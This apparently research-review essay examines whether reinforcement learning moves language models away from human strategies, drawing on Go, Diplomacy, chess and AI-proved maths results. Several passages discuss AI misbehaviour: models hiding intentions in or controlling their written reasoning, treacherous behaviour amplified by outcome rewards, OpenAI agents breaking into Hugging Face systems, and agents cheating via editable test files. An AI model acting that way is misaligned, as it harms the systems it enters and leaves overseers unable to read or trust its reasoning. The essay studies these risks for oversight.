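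Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked directly at whether reinforcement learning changes the strategies a model uses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems for 200 steps, then gave the base and trained models 240 questions and collected 16 answers per question from each. A language model sorted the answers by strategy, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

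In one programming task, the model had to find where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. Programmers learn binary search early, so the trained model switched to a known method rather than inventing one. The sample is also small. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time.

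The same training can also affect different models differently. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, a tuned model, on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. They explain this by describing answering as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. On this account, training on mathematics favours strategies that work in mathematics, and the preference carries over to questions that the model represents similarly, whether or not those strategies work there. Knowing the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning would not help predict which model would improve on those other tasks.

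The share also excludes reinforcement learning that reaches a model indirectly, through training on another model's outputs. Before Microsoft applied a tiny amount of reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning, it trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia likewise trained Llama-Nemotron on text from DeepSeek-R1.

### Does reinforcement learning mostly buy longer reasoning?

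Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models little for the compute it uses, and that it does so mainly by letting them make good use of longer reasoning. He began this analysis in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (inference is the computing a model does each time it answers). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his main calculation, which uses two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

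Early gains still required little extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord concluded that companies had nearly run out of gains that required so little extra compute.

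Even if Ord is right about where the gains come from, longer reasoning doesn't make a model easier to predict. In one of his examples, the trained model could make use of about 30 times as many tokens as before. With that many tokens, a model can try an approach, detect that it has failed and try several others, so it does within one answer much of the searching that would otherwise require a scaffold.

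Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs, but finds too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's graphs have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. Later models can also reach the same score with shorter reasoning. To answer about 27% of the problems on the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December.

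The best public data on scaling come from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments. They found that scores on new problems from the training collection follow an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%. Going from ten to a hundred times C_mid therefore adds only 8 points, which supports Ord's general claim of diminishing returns.

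However, the ceiling and steepness of the curve depend on the method. Changing the numerical precision of the network's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. A curve may therefore flatten because of a flaw in the recipe rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the final recipe, ScaleRL, also improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

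Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 chip-hours. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow regular power laws as compute grows. But Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts from the early part of a run were reliable for only some training mixtures and subjects. An overseer also can't use a forecast of a model's score to predict how the model will solve the problems.

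Models have improved a great deal since Ord's forecast, and one of them proved the cycle double cover conjecture, but companies haven't published how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Some of it came from better pretraining. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reports that improved pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

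### Giving up the safety of imitation

Soon after OpenAI released o1, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that the new training would remove useful properties of language models, including their tendency to do roughly what they appear to be doing. A model asked for help with a tax return is basically trying to help, and a model asked for a plan to eliminate cancer doesn't propose killing everyone who could get it. Demski thought that models had learned these common-sense concepts from human text but would lose them under heavy optimisation.

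The other property is readable reasoning. When an ordinary language model reasons step by step, the steps help mainly because of their English meaning. Outcome-based training rewards any text that leads to a better answer, so a model could in principle develop a private language. One commenter replied that models that reason out loud might be safer than the alternatives, provided their written reasoning still accurately reflects how they reach their answers.

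Both have turned out to be partly right. According to Pachocki, OpenAI avoids training on the reasoning itself, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, and reading it became one of the company's most important tools. He also says this method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning and now mix it with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise. It is also becoming less reliable because models can do more without written reasoning, which has little to do with Demski's complaint about rewards.

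Nadav Brandes made a similar distinction in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024). He accepted scaffolds that combine many calls to a model, and RLHF as long as it didn't greatly increase the model's abilities, but he objected to making the model itself more capable through open-ended reinforcement learning. He argued that imitation puts only weak pressure on a model to surpass people, whereas rewards for solving problems encourage planning ahead and set no limit at the human level. The results from search suggest that his distinction misses some of the danger, since a scaffold with a good evaluator can also find things that nobody expected.

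### A thin layer of goal-seeking

Byrnes agrees that imitation is the safer source of ability, but he thinks it still supplies nearly all of what current models can do. He thinks reinforcement learning adds a thin layer of consequentialism, or choosing actions for their results. He bases this on more than the amount of compute used. In *Foom & Doom 2* he notes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to write answers and makes relatively few changes to the weights.

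He also explains how even a thin layer of reinforcement learning could do damage. Some of a pretrained model's behaviour is reliably good in any situation, some looks good but would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and the rest is erratic. Suppose the proportions are 60%, 2% and 38%. RLHF can remove the erratic behaviour, but the people giving feedback can't tell reliable behaviour from treacherous behaviour, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1.

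RLVR then rewards success however the model achieves it. If treacherous behaviour succeeds 10% more often than other behaviour, and each round of training multiplies each kind in proportion to its success, the two kinds will be equally common after 36 rounds. Real training is less regular, and developers can slow the change by fixing tasks that reward cheating. Byrnes doesn't know whether they can stop it entirely.

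In February 2026 he defended this view again in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, citing the work of Yue and colleagues and of Karan and Du. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, so older papers may no longer apply. I think this objection is right, because those experiments can't show what happens in a run as large as Grok 4's.

The commenter also suggested, more optimistically, that a model that starts by imitating humans might keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning takes it beyond imitation. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new sciences. They can't use human text to decide which of their new ideas to keep, so they must select ideas by results. He argues that over the centuries this selection would dilute what they had learned from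 people. This process would be far longer than any current training run, and Byrnes doubts that today's kind of language model could carry it out at all.

### Does a trained character last?

Pachocki's warning is about models that companies are training now. He describes two main ways to make a model behave well. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Developers can also draw on the good behaviour in pretraining data, by adding suitable documents or steering the model towards the better-behaved characters it has learned to imitate.

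Pachocki thinks that good behaviour learned in pretraining isn't robust to further optimisation. He argues that training a model hard enough on very difficult objectives can teach it motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound well-meaning but justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Pachocki has access to internal experiments that outsiders can't see, but in his essay he gives no measurements of how much training it takes to produce this effect.

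*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers more hope that a model's early character lasts. It reports experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI made misalignment more common. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers suggested that good tendencies acquired earlier might give post-training a stable starting point.

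This is good evidence that what a model reads in pretraining can still affect its behaviour after post-training. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's view, because these models are small and he is concerned with heavy training on very hard objectives. A direct test would start with models that differ only in their pretraining documents, train them on such objectives for increasingly long periods, and measure how quickly the difference in behaviour shrinks.

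*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a different reason for hope. It argues that developers don't have to build systems whose long-term goals would remain safe under extreme optimisation, particularly while AI has only intermediate abilities. On that view, a somewhat alien character can be good enough if developers avoid giving the model such long-term goals. Reinforcement learning on longer and harder tasks makes these goals harder to avoid.

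Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model. He credits advances that OpenAI had long been working on. More capable models therefore don't have to behave worse. But we can't tell whether those advances offset the effects of reinforcement learning, because we don't know how much of it each model received.

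## Measuring departure from human practice, in games and in language models

Companies publish too little about training for outsiders to tell how far reinforcement learning has moved a model from its human starting point. A more direct approach is to compare a system's behaviour with a record of human behaviour. Board games have the best records, because players have written down millions of moves made under the same rules, and the result of a game helps show whether an unusual move was good.

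### AlphaGo and move 37

DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo in stages that resemble the training of current language models. A neural network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Reinforcement learning then improved its play in games against itself, and another network learned to predict the winner from any position. During a match, a search program used these networks to look ahead.

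In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. On move 37 of one game, it placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37*, AlphaGo's network estimated that a human would play there about one time in 10,000. A policy that always plays such a move diverges from the human-trained network by ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats.

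Move 37 stood out because it was good as well as improbable. A Go board offers hundreds of legal moves, and most of the improbable ones are mistakes.

The search could find it because the human probabilities only guided the search. A program of this kind simulates many continuations of the game. At each step, as Jacob, Wu and colleagues explain in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), it tries the move with the highest value of

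Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the human-trained network, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of simulations so far, and c is a constant.

If all moves have looked equally good so far, this rule divides the simulations roughly in proportion to P. A move with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore gets its first trial after about 10,000 simulations. If c is 5 and the move turns out to be 0.1 better than all the others, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, it will have received more than 80% of the first 100,000 simulations, and the program will play it.

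A program that stopped after 5,000 simulations would probably never have tried Move 37. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey found nothing in DeepMind's description that guarantees the search evaluates every legal move at least once. A network trained on human games can therefore prevent the search from ever trying a good move. Similarly, a base model can fail to sample a rare strategy, so reinforcement learning has no chance to reward it.

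### Playing without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random play and learning only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) said the new method was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. But DeepMind had also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and dropped some hand-designed inputs, so the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the human games.

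Ignoring human habits does little harm to a Go program's play. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the best strategy works whatever conventions the opponent follows. However, Jacob and colleagues note that players find the moves of such programs hard to understand even when they can explore the program's analysis themselves.

Human habits matter more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, so winning almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

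*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, trained by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitated people. It compares them with agents that used human games differently or not at all. Seven equal players would each average a score of 14.3%.

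| Agent | Use of human games | Score against other programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker KL penalty throughout training | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat imitators of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Began as an imitator, then trained without a penalty | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

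The scores against people come from a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Among players with at least five games, the two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so DORA probably did poorly here because it hadn't learned how people cooperate.

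Of these agents, DNVI is the most similar to a language model trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Starting from human play was not enough to keep it human-like, and its choices became less like people's as training went on. The penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play, which also improved its results because the other players were people. A developer who trains a model to prove theorems or find flaws in software gets no such benefit from human-like behaviour.

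### An imitator is not the same as a person

Jacob and colleagues had earlier tested whether search makes a program play more or less like people. They added a small search of 50 simulations to networks that imitated chess and Go players, and counted how often the program's top-ranked move was the one a person had played. A lower value of c in the search rule lets the program depart further from the imitating network's choices.

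| Setting | Chess, players rated 1900 to 1999 | Professional Go |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Search, c = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Search, c = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Search, c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Moving a little away from the imitator made the programs more like people. Good players look ahead, and a small search could supply some of the planning that the imitators had apparently missed. With more freedom, the programs moved away from both the imitator and people. The gains in accuracy were small, but the programs became much stronger, and some settings that improved accuracy won over 90% of games against the imitator alone.

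This complicates using a base model as a stand-in for people. A trained model that has moved away from its base model may have moved towards human practice, particularly on tasks that need planning.

The share of matching moves has its own weakness, which is that one unusual move barely changes the average. A program makes roughly a hundred moves in a long game of Go. If it plays like a person except for one move like move 37, its share of matching moves falls by at most about one percentage point.

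### New moves in Go and new ideas in chess

AlphaGo also changed how people play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each game, they found the first move at which the sequence of play no longer matched any earlier recorded game, and subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a novelty index. A game that first departs from known sequences on the ninth move has an index of 51.

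As the record of past games grows, it becomes harder to depart from it early in a game, and the index tended to fall over the decades. The index rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. The researchers also used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Before 2016, novel moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were about 0.09 points worse.

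Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played just before superhuman programs appeared, the rise in human novelty hardly changed.

The index is easy to calculate but crude, because calculating it takes no judgement about what a move means. If players reach a familiar position by making the usual moves in a different order, their game counts as novel. By move 21, 99% of games no longer match any game in the record, so the index can't distinguish a new idea at move 50 from a routine reply in a new position. The result also depends on the date of the record. Move 37 was very improbable based on the human games of 2016, but the training data of a language model trained today includes a great deal about it.

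Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas instead of new sequences in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by self-play. AlphaZero's network calculates thousands of internal numbers for each position. The researchers treated an idea as a weighted sum of these numbers, chosen so that positions in a line AlphaZero preferred scored higher than positions in lines its search had rejected. For plans that prevent something, they chose the sum so that positions in the preferred line scored lower.

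Many of these sums represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each idea to an earlier version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. This eliminated 97.6% of the ideas. They then took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in the AlphaZero positions than from patterns in the human ones. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining ideas.

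Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The study used few puzzles and had no comparison group, so some of this improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles. The grandmasters' comments add evidence that they had met something new. One of AlphaZero's plans was to gain space and open lines by pushing a pawn that sheltered its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The plans mostly combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb.

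This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because people who didn't foresee a plan could learn to find others like it. But the researchers had selected ideas that another network could learn from examples, so their results don't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The novelty test is also limited, because records of human games don't include moves that people understood but rejected.

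### Measures for language models

Language has no fixed list of legal moves, and many tasks have no final score. Researchers therefore use several substitutes for a game record.

**Probability under the base model** requires no list of strategies, so it can detect anything the base model would seldom write. Yue and colleagues used a version of this measure to check whether their trained models' reasoning was unusual. But an odd layout or a change of language also lowers the probability. A single plan may have millions of possible wordings, and the measure scores only one of them. Outsiders also can't apply it to most leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base models.

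**Strategy labels** come closer to what the typicality argument is about. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) created tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid, that several methods can solve. A program can identify the method used in each solution. Researchers can use such labels to count how often a model uses each method before and after training.

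Altabaa and Lafferty used the labels to test a way of finding strategies automatically. They added a variable to a pretrained model, so that it first chooses a value and then writes an answer that depends on it. Ordinary training left the variable unused, since the model could already write its usual answers without it. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to tokens that the base model had found hard to predict, which are often where methods diverge. If four tokens have losses of 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 nats, weighting them by loss gives the first token 87% of the weight. After this change, different values of the variable came to correspond to different methods.

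A fixed list of labels misses the strategies that matter most here, because it has no label for a method nobody has thought of. A person or a language model can sort answers without a fixed list, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but the number of strategies then depends on how finely the judge divides them. For example, two proofs by induction might count as one strategy or two.

**Similarity between outputs** measures variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models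 were nearly as alike, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the convergence. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues themselves describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

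Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they had departed from human practice. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. In a newer sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river metaphor, but neither study measured how often people would use it. The models may be repeating a human cliché as often as people do or overusing it, and either would be very different from inventing a metaphor that no person would choose.

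Similarity can also serve as a training signal. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave correct answers a bonus if their embeddings differed from those of earlier answers to the same problem, and restarted failed attempts from promising steps. Across six mathematics tests, a small model trained this way reached a pass@16 of 73.2%, compared with 66.4% with ordinary GRPO. The bonus alone gave about 70.6%, which suggests that it encouraged some useful variety. But a model could, in principle, also earn the bonus by rewording an old solution.

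**Drift in written reasoning** matters because overseers read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. The simplest measure is the share of words outside the expected language, which would detect the language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A broader measure is the reasoning's loss under a separate model trained only on ordinary text. If this loss rises during reinforcement learning, the reasoning is becoming less like ordinary text.

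Neither measure detects familiar words used with new meanings. If a model started writing "let me double-check" whenever it was about to guess, every word would still look normal. A stricter test is to replace the model's reasoning with a plain English paraphrase and have the model continue from there. If its answers get much worse, the original wording probably carried something that the paraphrase lost.

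Strange reasoning can still be human-like. People's private notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences, but people rarely publish them, so comparing a model's rough work with published text would exaggerate how far it had drifted from human practice.

### Odd wording around an ordinary method

Suppose 64 players enter a knockout tournament, and a model has to work out how many matches they will play. The usual method is to add up the rounds: 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. A quicker one is to notice that each match eliminates one player and that 63 players have to go. Imagine that the base model adds up the rounds in 99% of its answers and counts the losers in 1%. After training, the model gives one answer of each kind:

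| Answer | Length | Average loss under the base model | Total loss | Base model's use of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rounds, in strange shorthand | 30 tokens | 3.0 nats | 90 nats | 99% |
| Counts the losers, in plain English | 30 tokens | 0.8 nats | 24 nats | 1% |

Judged by its probability under the base model, the shorthand answer is much more unusual. Judged by its method, it is as ordinary as an answer can be. If each answer uses exactly one method, we can split the total loss into two parts:

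−ln P(answer) = −ln P(method) − ln P(wording, given the method).

The method accounts for 0.01 of the 90 nats of loss in the shorthand answer and 4.6 of the 24 in the plain answer. Wording makes up most of the loss in both cases, so an overseer who ranked answers by total loss would mainly be ranking them by style. The shorthand is still a problem for anyone who has to read the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model has found a new method.

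Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures in real outputs. When they asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of how varied the embeddings were rose from 43.7 to 120.2. They also had a language model sort the answers by their main idea. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. Many more of the poet-style answers could not be classified, however, so this count may have missed some new ideas. The rise in the embedding measure may reflect new vocabulary and sentence structure more than new ideas.

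### Why agents have no human reference

Open-ended agent work, such as repairing a large program or investigating a security breach, has no accepted human reference. A game record contains every move, but a software archive usually contains only the repair that a programmer submitted, not the files they read, the commands that failed or the shortcuts they decided against. An agent may depart furthest from human practice in the kinds of steps that the archive leaves out.

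People also rarely do the same job under the same conditions. A complete recording of one engineer's afternoon wouldn't show how much engineers differ from one another, which we need to know to tell whether an agent falls outside the human range. Agents may also have different tools, permissions and time limits from people. If an agent tries 400 passwords in a minute and a person doesn't, the difference may only be due to typing speed.

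Collecting new data from people has become harder because they now use language models. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people to answer three of their prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected language models had written most of the answers. Even participants who wrote their own answers may have picked up habits from AI, as professional Go players did.

A good reference would come from many people doing the same tasks as the agents, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, in supervised sessions without AI. It would include every command, even those that people later undid. The participants should include specialists as well as ordinary programmers, since a tactic that surprises a programmer may be routine for a security tester. Some tasks should offer a chance to cheat, such as an editable test file, because otherwise the reference couldn't show how often people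 cheat when they can.

Reviewers could then sort the recordings by strategy without knowing which came from agents. Researchers could also train an imitator on some of the human recordings and test how well it predicts the rest, as they did with chess, Go and Diplomacy. If it predicted agents much less accurately than it predicted new people, the agents would be outside the usual range of human variation.

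It takes a very large sample to show that a strategy is rare among people. If none of n people uses it, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/n of similar people would. With 100 people, that limit is 3%. To show that fewer than one person in 1,000 would do what the agent did, we would need about 3,000 people for a single task.

Programming contests offer an easier substitute, because thousands of people have submitted solutions to the same problems, many of them before language models could write useful code. Researchers could check these submissions to see whether an agent's finished program relies on a method that no contestant used. They would still know little about how the contestants worked, and contest problems are much narrower than the jobs companies now give to agents.

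## Mathematical proofs by AI: new to the training data, or only unforeseen by experts

Humans have documented mathematics better than most of the work that agents do. Mathematicians publish their methods, and specialists know the literature on a famous problem well enough to say where an idea came from and whether anyone expected it. In 2026, these specialists had hundreds of AI proofs to examine.

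### Four combinations

A proof can be novel or not, and experts can have foreseen it or not:

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Not novel** | Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, when someone asks for a proof of that | An answer to Erdős Problem 333 |
| **Novel** | The proof about the Navier-Stokes equations | The disproof of the unit distance conjecture |

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an AI solution to Problem 333, one of more than a thousand questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős collected on a website. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted the solution on Christmas morning in 2025, believing that no human had solved the problem. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

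The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's proof shows that they can give a fluid infinite speed at some points. Scientific American reports that the proof used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. People who knew their work could have foreseen this approach, though Córdoba was "a little bit in shock" when a model completed the proof.

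The typicality argument holds only if the "unforeseen" column is nearly empty.

### Predicting the win without the moves

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge observed that he couldn't realistically portray a character much more intelligent than himself, because he would have to be that intelligent to know what the character would do. Yudkowsky made a similar point about chess. Under the usual rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict who will probably win. But a spectator who could also predict the player's every move would be as strong as the player, because they could play those moves themselves.

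Experts have had trouble predicting whether AI will solve a problem, let alone the steps of its proof. In a 2022 article, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

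Some results also contradicted what experts believed. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, had often heard colleagues say with extreme confidence that it was 2. His *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is 9/4.

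The chess example also assumes that we know what the player wants. A request for a proof states the goal, and how the model reaches it affects nothing else. But an overseer who correctly predicts that an agent will finish a software job may still not know what else the agent will change along the way.

### Number fields of growing degree

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid, shrunk so that many diagonals have length 1. In the examples in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, each point away from the edges has 12 neighbours at distance 1 if the grid spacing is 1/5 (because 3² + 4² = 5² and 0² + 5² = 5²) and 16 if it is 1/√65.

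As the grid grows, a well-chosen spacing gives each point more such neighbours, but their number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved his conjecture.

We can write each point of the square grid as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Adding i to the ordinary fractions gives a number field of degree 2, in which each number has two coordinates. Adding solutions of more complicated equations gives fields of higher degree. In a field of degree 8, each number has eight coordinates, so the counterparts of whole numbers form an eight-dimensional grid. Projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives a much more intricate pattern than a square grid.

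These fields can also supply many more steps of length 1. In the square grid, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length 1 that goes 3/5 across and 4/5 up. In a suitable sequence of fields, a prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree grows. Different choices among these factors give different steps, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the degree.

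The number of points in the pattern, n, also grows exponentially. Suppose a field of degree 2f gives 1,000ᶠ points with an average of 2ᶠ neighbours at distance 1. That average is about n^0.1, because ln 2 / ln 1,000 ≈ 0.1, so the number of pairs grows like n^1.1. Any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture, however small the margin. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the simplified proof that nine mathematicians published with OpenAI's announcement, includes a worked example with an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1.

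Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people were likely to miss this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take points from a larger and larger region. This gives the same growth that Erdős found for every field of the relevant kind, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree.

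### How much of the disproof was new

Number theorists already knew how to build the fields used in the disproof, and had used similar ones to construct codes and dense packings of spheres. Another step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Noga Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree of the fields as a novel ingredient in this problem, while Understanding AI concludes that the model introduced no genuinely new techniques. The combination was still a surprise, and Alon writes that the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

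Even the growing degree wasn't an entirely new idea. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of increasing the degree when he looked for a counterexample himself, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. They had no particular reason to try before they saw the model's proof.

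Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, says that for a human to make the discovery, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most people believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. If each condition, given the ones before it, held for one mathematician in 20, all four would hold for one in 160,000.

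If a model is asked to settle the conjecture and has learned class field theory from its training data, it already meets the first and last conditions. If it meets the other two in an average of one attempt in 400, it has a 63% chance of meeting both at least once in 400 attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show how a solution can be very rare among people even when no single step would seem strange to a person.

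Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a k-bit hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so blind guessing finds a 20-bit idea about once in a million attempts. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length. "Look for a counterexample" counts as one bit if proof and disproof seem equally likely, but as −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits, for someone who thinks the conjecture has a 5% chance of being false.

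Gowers guesses that the hints for this disproof would be fairly short in total. He first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he expected models to soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

OpenAI's model probably didn't need much luck. According to Understanding AI, an OpenAI chart shows the model solving the problem in about half its attempts at the largest token budget. The publicly available GPT-5.5 also solved it after a small hint. So a solution that surprised the field was ordinary output for the trained model. Someone could have foreseen it by running that model a few times, but not from the human literature alone.

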